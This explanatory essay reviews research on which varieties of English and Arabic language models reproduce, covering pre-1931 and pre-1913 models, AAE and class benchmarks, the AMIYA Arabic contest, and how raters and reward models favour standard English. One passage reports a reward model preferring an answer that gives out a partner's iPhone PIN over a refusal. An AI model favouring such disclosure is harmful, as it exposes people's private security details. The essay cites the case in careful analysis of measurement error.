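Some developers define their target by date, training a model only on text from before a certain year so that it has no knowledge of later events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present their model Talkie as a way to simulate a conversation with someone from the past. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That date is legally convenient because earlier text is out of copyright in the United States, as Willison (2026) points out in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*.

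Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. They list what went into it:

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Books from Harvard Library | 97.68% |
| Books from the British Library | 1.69% |
| Parliamentary debates | 0.36% |
| Royal Society papers | 0.13% |
| Old Bailey court proceedings | 0.07% |
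| Literary texts | 0.06% |
| Dialogues, tracts, pamphlets and other prose | under 0.01% each |

The texts date from 1700 to 1913, and most are from the nineteenth century, so the typical writer in the corpus was probably dead by 1913. That writer had published a book that Harvard Library acquired and kept. A housemaid of 1913 could appear in the corpus as a character in a novel or as a witness at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, but hardly ever as an author.

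The court proceedings are the closest thing to ordinary people's speech in the corpus, although the testimony passed through shorthand writers and editors. They contain about 39 million tokens, several times as many as the conversational part of the British National Corpus, so Luo and colleagues could have given spoken testimony more weight or trained a separate model on it. Their choice makes sense because they wanted a capable model, and 39 million tokens would be far too few to train one, but it means the model represents the language of books.

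The conversational examples have a similar bias. For one version of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues prepared 30 longer dialogues, half from parliamentary debates and the rest from sources such as catechisms and the works of Lucian and Dickens. The chat version of Talkie was trained on etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, encyclopedias and poetry collections, according to *talkie*, its code repository. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) prints a sample answer advising a man who calls on a lady to send up his card and visit no more than once a fortnight in winter. This resembles an etiquette book much more than anything a typical person of 1930 would have said aloud.

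Developers of these models test the cutoff date with some care. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising 2,344 historical events were to each model, and found that events after the model's cutoff were more surprising. They also report that Talkie could name the US president of 1936, so its training data included some text from after its cutoff. They have no comparable test of whose language the model reproduces.

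Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, examined the training corpus of their model, which consists of British and some American texts from 1800 to 1875. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the collection, and masculine pronouns are five times as common as feminine ones. Pronouns mainly show whom the texts are about, but the imbalance fits what historians know about who published. Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue against correcting such biases because a cleaned-up archive would falsify the period. That argument works well for a model of Victorian print, but it doesn't make the model a guide to how Victorians talked, since women and servants spoke as much as anyone.

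There are no living speakers of Victorian English to judge whether a passage is genuine. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two humanities scholars to tell genuine Victorian passages from generated ones, each scholar mistook about 40% of the genuine passages for generated ones.

This matters when people treat such a model as evidence of what people in the past believed. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or a current model. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. They changed their views of past people in general after using a model of what some of those people had printed. Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model cannot establish what a historical population believed, and that archives reflect what people chose to produce and preserve.

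### What auditors can establish

An audit can measure what a filter does if the auditors have the text from before and after it. It can also reveal large imbalances between kinds of source, such as 97.7% library books, without a classifier. It is much less reliable at identifying who wrote the text, and a better classifier would only partly help. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections with language models, argues that without records of where its text came from, a collection represents the use of a platform rather than a community. Only the people who collect the text can keep such records reliably. Deas and colleagues tried to identify the kinds of website their AAE documents came from by checking the addresses against a list of about 99,000 popular sites, but only 5% matched.

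Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because OpenAI and Meta have not released it. Some open corpora are modeled on commercial ones, so findings from the open corpora may apply to the commercial ones too, but nobody outside the companies can check.

A group's weight in training depends on its share of the tokens, which even an accurate count of documents doesn't measure. In RedPajama-v2, the documents that Deas and colleagues treated as African American English (AAE) were about a third shorter on average than those in white mainstream English, so AAE's share of the tokens may be even smaller than its share of the documents.

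A model can produce AAE even when only a small share of its training data is in the dialect. OLMo-2-7B produced AAE features when Kou and colleagues asked for them, although the classifier labelled only about 0.02% of the documents in the model's main training collection as AAE. That share still amounts to about 600,000 of the collection's 3.1 billion documents.

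## How model speech compares with recorded speech

A model that can produce AAE may still use its features far more or less often than AAE speakers do. To check, researchers count the features in the model's output and in a reference corpus, a set of human recordings or texts. The result depends on the model, whose speech the corpus contains, and the setting it comes from. None of the models tested below was among the leading ones by late 2026, so their exact scores matter less today than what each kind of comparison can measure.

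### AAE in interviews and in tweets

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B. They used two reference corpora. The Corpus of Regional African American Language contains 272 transcribed interviews with native speakers of African American English (AAE) from eastern and southern American cities. The other is a random sample of about 110,000 tweets from a 2013 collection by Blodgett and colleagues, who had identified the tweets as likely AAE.

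Dunlap and McCoy asked each model for 1,000 interviews and 750 batches of 250 tweets. A program then searched all the texts for seven grammatical features. For five of these features, the table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contain the feature. Negative concord is the use of two or more negatives to express a single negation, as in "nobody knows nothing", and double modals are combinations such as "might can".

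| Feature and setting | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ain't*, interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| *Ain't*, tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual *be*, interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual *be*, tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Omitted *is* or *are*, interviews | 355 | above 355 | 291 | 633 |
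| Omitted *is* or *are*, tweets | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| Double modals, interviews | 26 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Double modals, tweets | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Dunlap and McCoy conclude that models usually underuse AAE features, but the results often depend on whether the comparison is with interviews or tweets. GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* less than half as often as people did in interviews, but twice as often as they did in tweets. Gemma 2 used *ain't* three times as often as the interviewees, but slightly less often than people on Twitter. Even the same generated texts can match one corpus and not the other. Gemma's interviews contain *ain't* in 254 sentences per 10,000, which is far more than in the human interviews but almost exactly the rate in the tweets.

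The human figures also differ partly because of sentence length. Interview sentences average about 60 characters and tweet sentences about 35, so an interview sentence has more room for any feature. Negative concord is twice as common in the interviews per sentence, but only about a fifth more common per character. *Ain't* is more common in the tweets, and counting per character widens that gap to about five times.

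The interviewees were born between 1890 and 2005, so an average over all of them doesn't describe any particular generation. The prompts specified an imagined interviewee's gender and city, in the same proportions as in the corpus, but not their age. Suppose the older half of the interviewees never used habitual *be* and the younger half used it in 60 sentences per 10,000. The average would be 30, about the figure in the table. A model that imitated the younger half perfectly would seem to use the feature twice as often as it should.

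The tweets have a different bias. They were chosen because their wording pointed to AAE, so they probably overstate how often the same people use such words in their tweets overall. Dunlap and McCoy acknowledge that the tweets contain elements of AAE but don't necessarily come from native speakers.

The two prompts also differed. For the tweets, Dunlap and McCoy requested AAE by name. For the interviews, they didn't name a dialect but told the model to speak naturally as an African American man or woman from a certain city. GPT-4o mini wrote *ain't* in only about seven sentences across all 1,000 interviews. It used the word often enough in tweets, so it probably wrote mostly standard English for the interviewees. The interviews therefore test how a model represents the speech of African Americans in general, while the reference corpus contains only speakers of AAE.

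The least reliable figures are those for omitted *is* and *are*. The program was 96% accurate for this feature on a small set of hand-labelled interview sentences. But it found the feature in only about 3.5% of all interview sentences, so a program that never found any could be about as accurate. The words that most often came before a supposedly missing verb include "me" and "him", which suggests that the program also counted phrases like "made me happy", where no verb is missing. This would explain how GPT-4o mini could have the highest omission rate in interviews that contain almost no *ain't*.

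Counting per sentence also ignores how many chances a speaker had to use a feature, unlike Labov's omission rates for *is*. Dunlap and McCoy asked the models for a continuous life story rather than a question-and-answer interview. This difference may well affect the grammar, because a story told mostly in the past tense offers few places for habitual *be* or a missing *is*, though Dunlap and McCoy doubt that it does.

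Dunlap and McCoy checked that the human figures were stable by drawing ten random subsets of sentences from the interviews, and found similar rates in all of them. This shows that the corpus has enough sentences, but not that the speakers resemble each other, because every subset mixes all the ages and cities. The check may also have used the wrong corpus. In the subsets, *ain't* is nearly as common as negative concord, as it is in the tweets, but in the interviews it is only a sixth as common.

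Whether an imitation is convincing depends on its content as well as its grammar. Dunlap and McCoy read ten of each model's interviews and found many stories of absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. They didn't count how many of the real interviewees told such stories, so it is hard to say how far the models exaggerated. The close resemblance between the generated stories and their repeated phrases are better evidence of caricature.

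### Social class and sailing

The interviews at least come from people linguists had identified as AAE speakers. Researchers studying social class online seldom know who the writers are. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, inferred class from what people wrote about.

For the lower class, the researchers collected Reddit posts from forums on poverty, benefits and frugality, and YouTube videos in which people discuss these subjects in the first person. For the upper class, they chose material about hobbies that earlier research links to wealth, such as golf and sailing. They avoided forums about being rich because wealthy people seldom discuss their money, and such forums mostly attract people who want to become rich. On Reddit, they included only people who had posted or commented at least ten times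 across at least three of the chosen forums. They took at most one post from each person, so heavy posters count no more than anyone else, unlike in most training data.

Bassignana and colleagues gave the first 25 words of each text to four models from 2025, including GPT-5, and asked them to write the rest. They compared the models' endings with the real ones on 94 measures, such as word length, pronouns and sentence structure. On Reddit, 31 of these measures differed significantly between the two groups of people.

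The models adapted only slightly to the opening words of a post. When the prompt also stated the writer's class, they distinguished more between classes, but often exaggerated or reversed the real differences. With class stated, all four models used shorter words for lower-class writers than those writers really used, and longer words for upper-class writers than those writers really used. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 also wrote longer endings for upper-class writers than for lower-class writers, although the real upper-class posts were shorter.

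Bassignana and colleagues also report that models tend to follow upper-class style better. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from an extra test with one model, Gemma 3, on Reddit posts only. They showed the model between 20 and 80 words of each post and measured how far its ending was from the real one:

distance = average over all features of |log(model's rate / people's rate)|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match, and a feature used at twice the human rate counts the same as one used at half that rate. The distance changed little as the model saw more words. At 80 words, it was smaller for the upper-class posts, a difference Bassignana and colleagues call a "latent tendency".

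Even if every model did the same, the result might have nothing to do with class. People often describe equipment when writing about a boat and tell a personal story when writing about unpaid rent. The lower-class posts contain more pronouns, verbs and expressions of time, as one would expect of personal stories by anyone. Gemma 3 may simply be better at continuing posts about hobbies than stories about debt.

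Subject matter probably affects the measures Bassignana and colleagues used, although they argue that the measures capture structure instead. Of the 94 measures, 67 come from Biber, who used them to show how language changes with the situation. Bassignana and colleagues also checked their groups against earlier research in which people with higher incomes wrote text that was harder to read. The upper-class posts were slightly harder, with averages of 7.18 and 7.04 American school grades on one common scale. This gap is weak confirmation, and the choice of subject matter could have produced it.

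The proxy also misclassifies some people and leaves out most others. A millionaire with frugal habits may count as lower class, and a cleaner who posts only about football doesn't appear. Bassignana and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on proxies and leave out the middle class. Asking writers for their income or occupation and then comparing posts on the same subject would be more convincing.

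The finding about prompts that name a class is better supported. The posts and their subjects stayed the same while the wording of the prompt changed, so the label must have caused the larger distinctions.

### Scoring Arabic by country

Some tests score a model's text with a classifier trained on a reference corpus, rather than comparing the text with the corpus directly. One example is AMIYA, a competition at VarDial 2026, a workshop in Rabat on dialects and closely related languages. Six teams entered 45 systems for writing the dialects of Morocco, Egypt, Palestine, Syria and Saudi Arabia. The organisers measured dialect with ADI2, the fidelity score that Robinson and colleagues devised for AL-QASIDA. ADI2 multiplies one classifier's rating of how dialectal a text is by another's probability that the text comes from the requested country.

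Multiplying the two numbers assumes they are independent. A reply that isn't in Arabic scores zero. Neither classifier tests whether the text makes sense or answers the question, so a jumble of Moroccan words can score well.

Native speakers also rated each team's main system for fluency, from 1 to 5, and for how well it did what the user asked, from 1 to 3. For translation, the organisers used chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short runs of characters and words. These are the Moroccan results for the four teams that entered:

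| Team | ADI2 | Fluency | Follows the request | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-IDS (Singapore) | 70.1% | 1.43 | 1.40 | 8.6 |
| Maastricht | 67.9% | 3.37 | 1.97 | 30.0 |
| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi) | 56.9% | 3.20 | 2.04 | 22.7 |
| Aladdin-FTI | 37.8% | 3.15 | 1.78 | 32.3 |

The system with the best dialect score was the worst by every other measure. To build it, Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (*NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*, 2026) trained a dialect classifier and used its predictions to sort answers by language models. If the classifier placed an answer in the right dialect, the answer became an example to prefer. If not, it became an example to avoid, and a machine translation of it into the dialect became the preferred version. They then trained the model towards the preferred answers, regardless of their quality as answers.

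Two of the team's other entries show the effect of this training more directly, because both started from Qwen 2.5. One was trained only to translate, and the other was also trained on preferred answers. The extra training raised the Moroccan ADI2 score from 32.0% to 68.5% but cut the score for translation from English from 24.0 to 11.9.

Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, also optimised for ADI2, but combined it with chrF++ to choose among the outputs of several versions of their model. This worked fairly well in Moroccan Arabic. In Saudi Arabic, their system had by far the highest ADI2 score, at 46.4%, but the lowest fluency, at 2.38. In all five dialects, the main system with the highest ADI2 score was not the most fluent.

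The ADI2 score also marks down speech that is shared across borders, because its country classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the countries. A sentence that is equally normal in Palestine, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon would get about 0.25 for Palestine, so its ADI2 score could be no higher than 25%, however good the Palestinian dialect. This may be one reason no system scored above 13.3% in that dialect. A developer can raise the score by favouring words that only Palestinians use over words they share with their neighbours, although the shared words may be a large part of how Palestinians talk.

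ADI2 treats Palestinians and Syrians as separate populations, but in the human ratings one Jordanian judged both sets of replies. This rater was a native speaker of Levantine Arabic who had lived in Syria for many years. Using the same rater for both matters less for judging fluency than it would for judging whether a word is Palestinian. A native speaker of Egyptian and Gulf Arabic judged the Egyptian and Saudi replies, and a Moroccan judged the Moroccan ones. All three raters were also among the organisers, and with only one rater per dialect, nobody can tell how far another speaker would have agreed.

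On the fluency scale, a 3 means that a reply is clearly not native Arabic, and a 4 means that it is understandable but probably not native. Maastricht's Moroccan replies scored 3.37, higher than its rivals' replies, but this does not show that a Moroccan would take them for Moroccan. The scale also accepts Modern Standard Arabic, so a polished reply in the formal language could get the top score.

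VarDial's organisers similarly conclude from the results that a model can earn a high ADI2 score by repeating the prompt or inserting dialect words, without producing a coherent sentence.

### Whether models "correct" AAE

When a model writes freely, dialect is hard to separate from subject matter. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids this by starting from sentences that people wrote. The researchers took 17,479 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and had Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into standard American English. They split each version into a beginning and an ending, and tested which ending six open models favoured after each beginning. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

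One of their measures is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an ending of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token))

where each p is the probability the model gave to a token after seeing everything before it. All six models found the standard endings more predictable on average, even after a beginning in AAE. The researchers also asked the models outright which ending was better. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, a version of DeepSeek-R1 chose about equally, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time. Gemma's exception may not be stable, because on a separate set of 2,000 tweets from the same collection it chose the AAE ending only 42.9% of the time.

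This design has an advantage over comparing averages, because the two endings are supposed to mean the same thing and the original tweet shows which one the writer used. It doesn't show models correcting anyone, since nobody asked them to edit the tweets. The models do respond to the dialect of the beginning. On the separate set, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 39.3% of the time after an AAE beginning and 10.9% after a standard one, though this shift was too small to match what the writers did.

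The perplexity results have at least two other possible explanations. A person wrote each AAE ending and a language model wrote each standard one, and models may find machine-written text more predictable in any dialect. The researchers also had Gemini translate the standard versions back into AAE, so they could test this by comparing machine-written endings in both dialects. Spelling may also matter, because people write "Imma" in several ways and a model that predicts the phrase has to divide its probability among them, while "I'm going to" has one usual spelling.

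The researchers then tried to change the models' behaviour without retraining them. They computed the average difference between a model's internal values for AAE and for standard text, and added it as the model wrote. Three native speakers of AAE on the research team compared continuations of 200 AAE beginnings without knowing which came from the altered models. They judged the altered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original version in 9.8%. They also flagged 35.2% of the original continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the altered ones. Models that lean towards standard English can also overdo AAE, which would not show up in a test that only checks which of two fixed endings a model prefers.

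The six models have between 14 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The older ones, such as Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. The study is good evidence about how those models treat tweets, but it provides little evidence about larger and newer models, or about AAE in conversation.

### Handling a dialect and producing it

Tests of finished models can't show which stage of training makes them avoid or overdo a dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (4 to 8 billion parameters) for Australian, Indian and Northern British English, and tested them after each stage.

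The first stage was further training on about 20 million tokens of raw text from 18 of the national corpora in the International Corpus of English. The source population was adults educated in English, and the texts were mostly formal or semi-formal. The corpus divides English by country, so it has no separate section for the north of England.

The later stages relied on lists of features instead of speakers. Painter and colleagues took standard English answers from an existing dataset and had a program rewrite them by rule. The rules came from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record which grammatical features occur in which varieties of English. For two of the three training methods they compared, they also rewarded the model for producing these features:

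dialect reward = log(1 + Σ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that feature i is present. This made up 80% of the total reward, and the rest was for preserving the meaning of a reference answer.

The GRPO method raised the feature score most, but it came last when Painter and colleagues had people and a language model pick the most dialectal of three methods' outputs. For Indian and Northern British English, human judges gave about half their votes to DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't use the feature score as a reward. In a separate count, GRPO's output had the fewest visible dialect features for Llama and Qwen, though the evidence for Gemma was less clear.

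Painter and colleagues blame the database, which records whether a feature exists in a variety, not whether listeners notice it. The reward formula may also contribute, because it adds up the classifier's probabilities for each feature. Suppose the classifier gives each of the 38 Indian English features a probability of 0.1. The sum is 3.8, which earns a higher reward than a text with three unmistakable features and no others, whose sum is about 3. A model could therefore score well by weakly suggesting many features without clearly using any. The reward also keeps rising as features accumulate, whereas a model that imitates people should use them only as often as people do.

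These differences were almost absent from tests of understanding. The four versions of Llama scored between 81.0% and 82.6% at recognising the sentiment of Indian English texts, although judges heard clear differences in what some of them wrote. Painter and colleagues call this a gap between robustness and generation. The training stages that most changed how a model wrote were different from those that determined how well it handled dialect. This is stronger evidence of a difference between the two abilities than Robinson and colleagues' comparison of translation scores, because Painter and colleagues altered the training and measured both.

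The evidence on how dialectal the output sounds is weaker. It covers only Llama and rests on 25 prompts and two judges per variety, who were native or near-native speakers but not dialect specialists. Excluding ties, the judges rated the dialect-trained model's output more dialectal than the ordinary version's in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English the figure was 48%, but the judges' agreement was barely above chance, so that result means little.

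The judges also compared models only with each other. Nobody compared the output with the recordings in the International Corpus of English, or with answers that people from Leeds or Delhi gave to the same 25 prompts. A model could therefore be rated more dialectal than another without being closer to how people speak, and a parody could easily get the higher rating. One Northern British example contains the phrase "decisions that align with me core values". The pronoun is northern, but the rest of the phrase is what a chat assistant would write.

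## How post-training and its raters shift the target

Much of the tone that people recognise as a chat assistant's comes from post-training. The people who write example answers and choose between the model's outputs at this stage are far fewer than those who wrote the raw text, and developers seldom pick them for the way they speak. Even so, a slight preference among them can change how a model writes to everyone.

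### Forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI found them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them partly by how often their judgements matched the researchers' own. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

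According to Ouyang and colleagues, the model learned the preferences of three groups rather than those of humanity as a whole: about 40 contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the OpenAI customers whose prompts they worked on. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money OpenAI had only one person judge most of them. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, liked the model about as much as the first group did, so the result didn't depend on those particular 40 people. But the second group came from the same two companies, so their ratings provide little evidence about anyone who doesn't do this kind of work.

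The instructions covered whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, not which variety of English they should use. A rater who finds standard English more professional can still mark an answer as more helpful because it is in standard English.

### From 60% to 98%

A model trained on example answers, like one trained on raw text, does best when it uses standard English and dialect in the same proportions as the writers. Training on ratings works differently, as a hypothetical example shows.

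Suppose a model answers half its users in standard English and half in a dialect, and the answers are equally good in every other way. Raters compare pairs, one answer of each kind, and choose the standard one 60% of the time. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual method sets the scores so that

P(raters choose standard) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_standard − r_dialect)))

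For this to equal 0.6, the standard answer must score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, more than the dialect one.

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. If the score were all that counted, the best policy would be to write standard English every time, because it always earns 0.405 more. Developers usually prevent such extremes by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is

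new odds = old odds × exp((r_standard − r_dialect) / β)

where the odds are the number of standard answers for each dialect answer. The old odds here are 1, so the new odds are 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of standard answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A β of 0.1 is a common choice. DPO, one of the methods Painter and colleagues compared, optimizes for the same compromise without a separate reward model. Real training usually doesn't fully reach that compromise, so these figures show how strong the effect can be but don't predict what any given model will do.

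The raters' 60% can also arise in two ways. Every rater may choose the standard answer six times in ten, or six raters in ten may always choose it while the other four always choose the dialect. The reward model is the same either way, but in the second case 40% of the raters end up with a model that almost never writes the kind of answer they chose. More ratings from the same pool would only make the 0.405 estimate more precise.

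### American spelling in the training examples

Developers rarely publish their ratings, but some datasets are public. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 of them for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour". They found 28.9 million occurrences, of which 76% were American. American forms were the majority in every dataset and reached 81% in those made for preferences, reward models and safety.

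These figures don't show that raters prefer American English, because preference data normally contains both the answers raters chose and the ones they rejected. If both sets are 81% American, the comparisons wouldn't train a reward model to favor either spelling. Detecting a preference would require counting the forms in chosen and rejected answers separately.

The range across datasets is more suggestive. The American share ranged from 65% in Databricks Dolly, which employees of an American software company wrote by hand, to 90% in a WizardLM dataset that a language model generated. Two datasets with different subjects are weak evidence, but developers often train new models on the output of older ones, as Shang and colleagues did with Claude's translations into Darija. The people who set the target may then include the raters of an earlier model at another company.

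### Reward models and AAE

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models directly on AAE. They took 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to rewrite them in AAE. The program applied ten grammar rules, then rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. They also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly an AAE tweet and its standard English version.

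| Test of 17 reward models | Result |
|---|---|
| Picking the better answer | All less accurate in AAE, by 4 points on average |
| Standard or rewritten AAE version of an answer | All scored the standard version higher |
| The same, after a prompt in AAE | All scored the standard version higher |
| Standard or AAE version of a text by a person | 6 scored standard higher, 9 AAE, 2 neither |

Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards standard English even when the user writes in African American English (AAE). The texts rewritten into AAE support this, but some were rewritten poorly. One answer has "eat otha" for "each other" and "divusity" for "diversity". A reward model that penalises garbled spelling would give such answers lower scores whatever it had learned about AAE.

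One example fits this explanation well. When a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model favoured the answer that refused. In the AAE version, it favoured the answer "1234". The rules had turned the refusal into a passage about "deh owner of deh device" but left "1234" unchanged. The model may have been reacting more to the damaged refusal than to the dialect of the question. Such errors still matter if reward models make them with real users' spelling, but showing that dialect is the cause would require a test with equally misspelt standard English.

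The human-written texts avoid this problem and show no consistent penalty. But they are also an imperfect test, because Mire and colleagues had to score tweets as if they were answers to an empty prompt. Pairs of answers that AAE speakers wrote to real questions would be a much better test.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for gaps between AAE and standard English at each stage of a model's life, using the same reasoning problems in both dialects for most of the tests. Some of the gaps appear before any rater is involved:

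- In splitting text into tokens, the programs that do this needed about 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE. But making models read one character at a time did not remove the difference in accuracy, which widened in five of nine models and narrowed in four.
- In models trained only on raw text, perplexity was about 1.75 times as high for the AAE versions. The changes that a problem would make to a model's internal numbers also differed between the two dialects. They were less alike for two versions of one problem (a similarity of 0.35) than for two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57).
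- In finished models, accuracy was lower on AAE questions. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, got 91.1% right in standard English and 88.0% in AAE.

These results make it unlikely that raters alone cause models' difficulties with AAE. They don't show how much each stage contributes, since Elle trained no models. They also concern understanding AAE more than writing it.

Elle's tests of ten reward models bear more directly on what a model learns to write. The models scored single words as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?", and words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", tended to score higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence that the models reward dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer in any variety of English.

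Elle concludes from a further test with complete problems that reward models penalise dialect words in context but favour the same words in isolation. However, the test changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, so it doesn't measure how the models treat an answer in AAE. Five reward models gave higher scores when the question was in standard English, three gave higher scores when it was in AAE, and two showed no clear difference.

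These differences probably would not affect a model's output either. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one question would leave those comparisons unchanged, so a difference in scores between two questions has no fixed meaning. It also cancels out of the formula for the new odds, which depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question.

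### The dispute over "delve"

The most public argument about raters is over the word "delve." In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 scientific abstracts. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in those abstracts, compared with 0.3 in human abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database, and 0.5 in Wikipedia.

*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) examines a popular explanation for AI's use of "delve". In *The Guardian* in 2024, Alex Hern wrote that the word is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers had passed it on through the examples they supplied. If he was right, a small group of workers had put their own variety of English into a product used worldwide.

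Ugwuanyi checked a large corpus of online news and found "delve into" most often in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top, which is good evidence that the word isn't distinctively Nigerian. This doesn't quite refute Hern, because Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States and was writing about business English, not news.

Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and 20 similar words in the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. But each country's corpus has only about a million words, so a rare word would appear just once or twice, which is too few to compare countries.

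A stronger objection to Hern's account is the size of the increase. Even if Nigerians used "delves" ten times as often as Wikipedia's writers do, a model that copied them would use it about 5 times per million words, not 183. Something must have amplified the word, and training on ratings could do that.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility. They had two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, one with post-training and one without, continue the same abstracts. Post-training raised the rate of the verb "underscore" from 4 to 125 per million words. They also recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few. After excluding careless answers, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4%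 of which favoured the abstract with more of these words.

Even a preference this small could have a visible effect. With β at 0.1, the formula for the new odds shows that a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by about 2.6. That is much less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore", and the preference for any single word was probably even smaller, since the abstracts differed in many words at once. Either Meta's training had a much stronger effect than this, or something else contributed. The two versions of Llama also differ in their training on example answers, which could have introduced the words even without ratings.

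Other results are less clear. "Nuanced" rose more than any other word in the Llama comparison, but when the abstract with more of the favoured words contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time. In Juzek and Ward's earlier study, 201 people in India judged similar pairs. They showed no overall preference for the words and disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. "Delve" was notorious by then, so raters in both studies may have been avoiding what they took for machine writing.

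Neither experiment included British or American raters, so neither can show that the preference comes from African or Indian English. As Juzek and Ward point out, raters also tend to be young, and people skimming unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. An American student in a hurry might choose the same abstracts. There is fairly good evidence that post-training spread these words, but hardly any that the raters' variety of English was the reason.

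The mistaken belief has also done harm. In 2024, Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi quotes Nigerians who replied that they learned such words at school and that foreign students already have to prove they didn't cheat.

### Who ranks the chatbots

Members of the public, as well as paid raters, shape models through their preferences. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and developers closely watch the resulting rankings. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public dataset connected with the site. They found that 458 (76.3%) were in English, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users, a figure they attribute to the ITU. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

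The comparison suggests that a ranking based on the site's conversations has very little information about how well a model writes Arabic or Hindi. Zahra and colleagues go further and infer that the site's rankings reflect the tastes of English-speaking early adopters. But the dataset records the language of prompts, not who voted, and someone in Lagos or Manila may well write to a chatbot in English. The 25.9% also apparently assigns each person one language, although many people use several online. The figures therefore don't show how many visitors were American or how many grew up speaking English.

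The same audit has a clearer example of one person's influence, this time on a test's questions rather than on votes. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, has 4,326 questions, and 117 of them ask when a town in Colombia was founded. Zahra and colleagues trace these to a single contributor. In a count by country, Colombia would look unusually well covered, mostly because of that contributor's interest in founding dates.

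### The case for a standard default

A developer could accept all this and still want an assistant to reply in standard English. More people can read it than can read any one dialect, and many users want text they can send to an employer or a landlord. An assistant that guesses a user's dialect may guess wrong or seem to be mocking the user.

Some evidence suggests that dialect speakers agree. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. The speakers in *DialectLLM* also preferred replies in an assistant's style. Part of the reason may be that the chatbots imitated the dialect badly, and speakers might not object to a better imitation.

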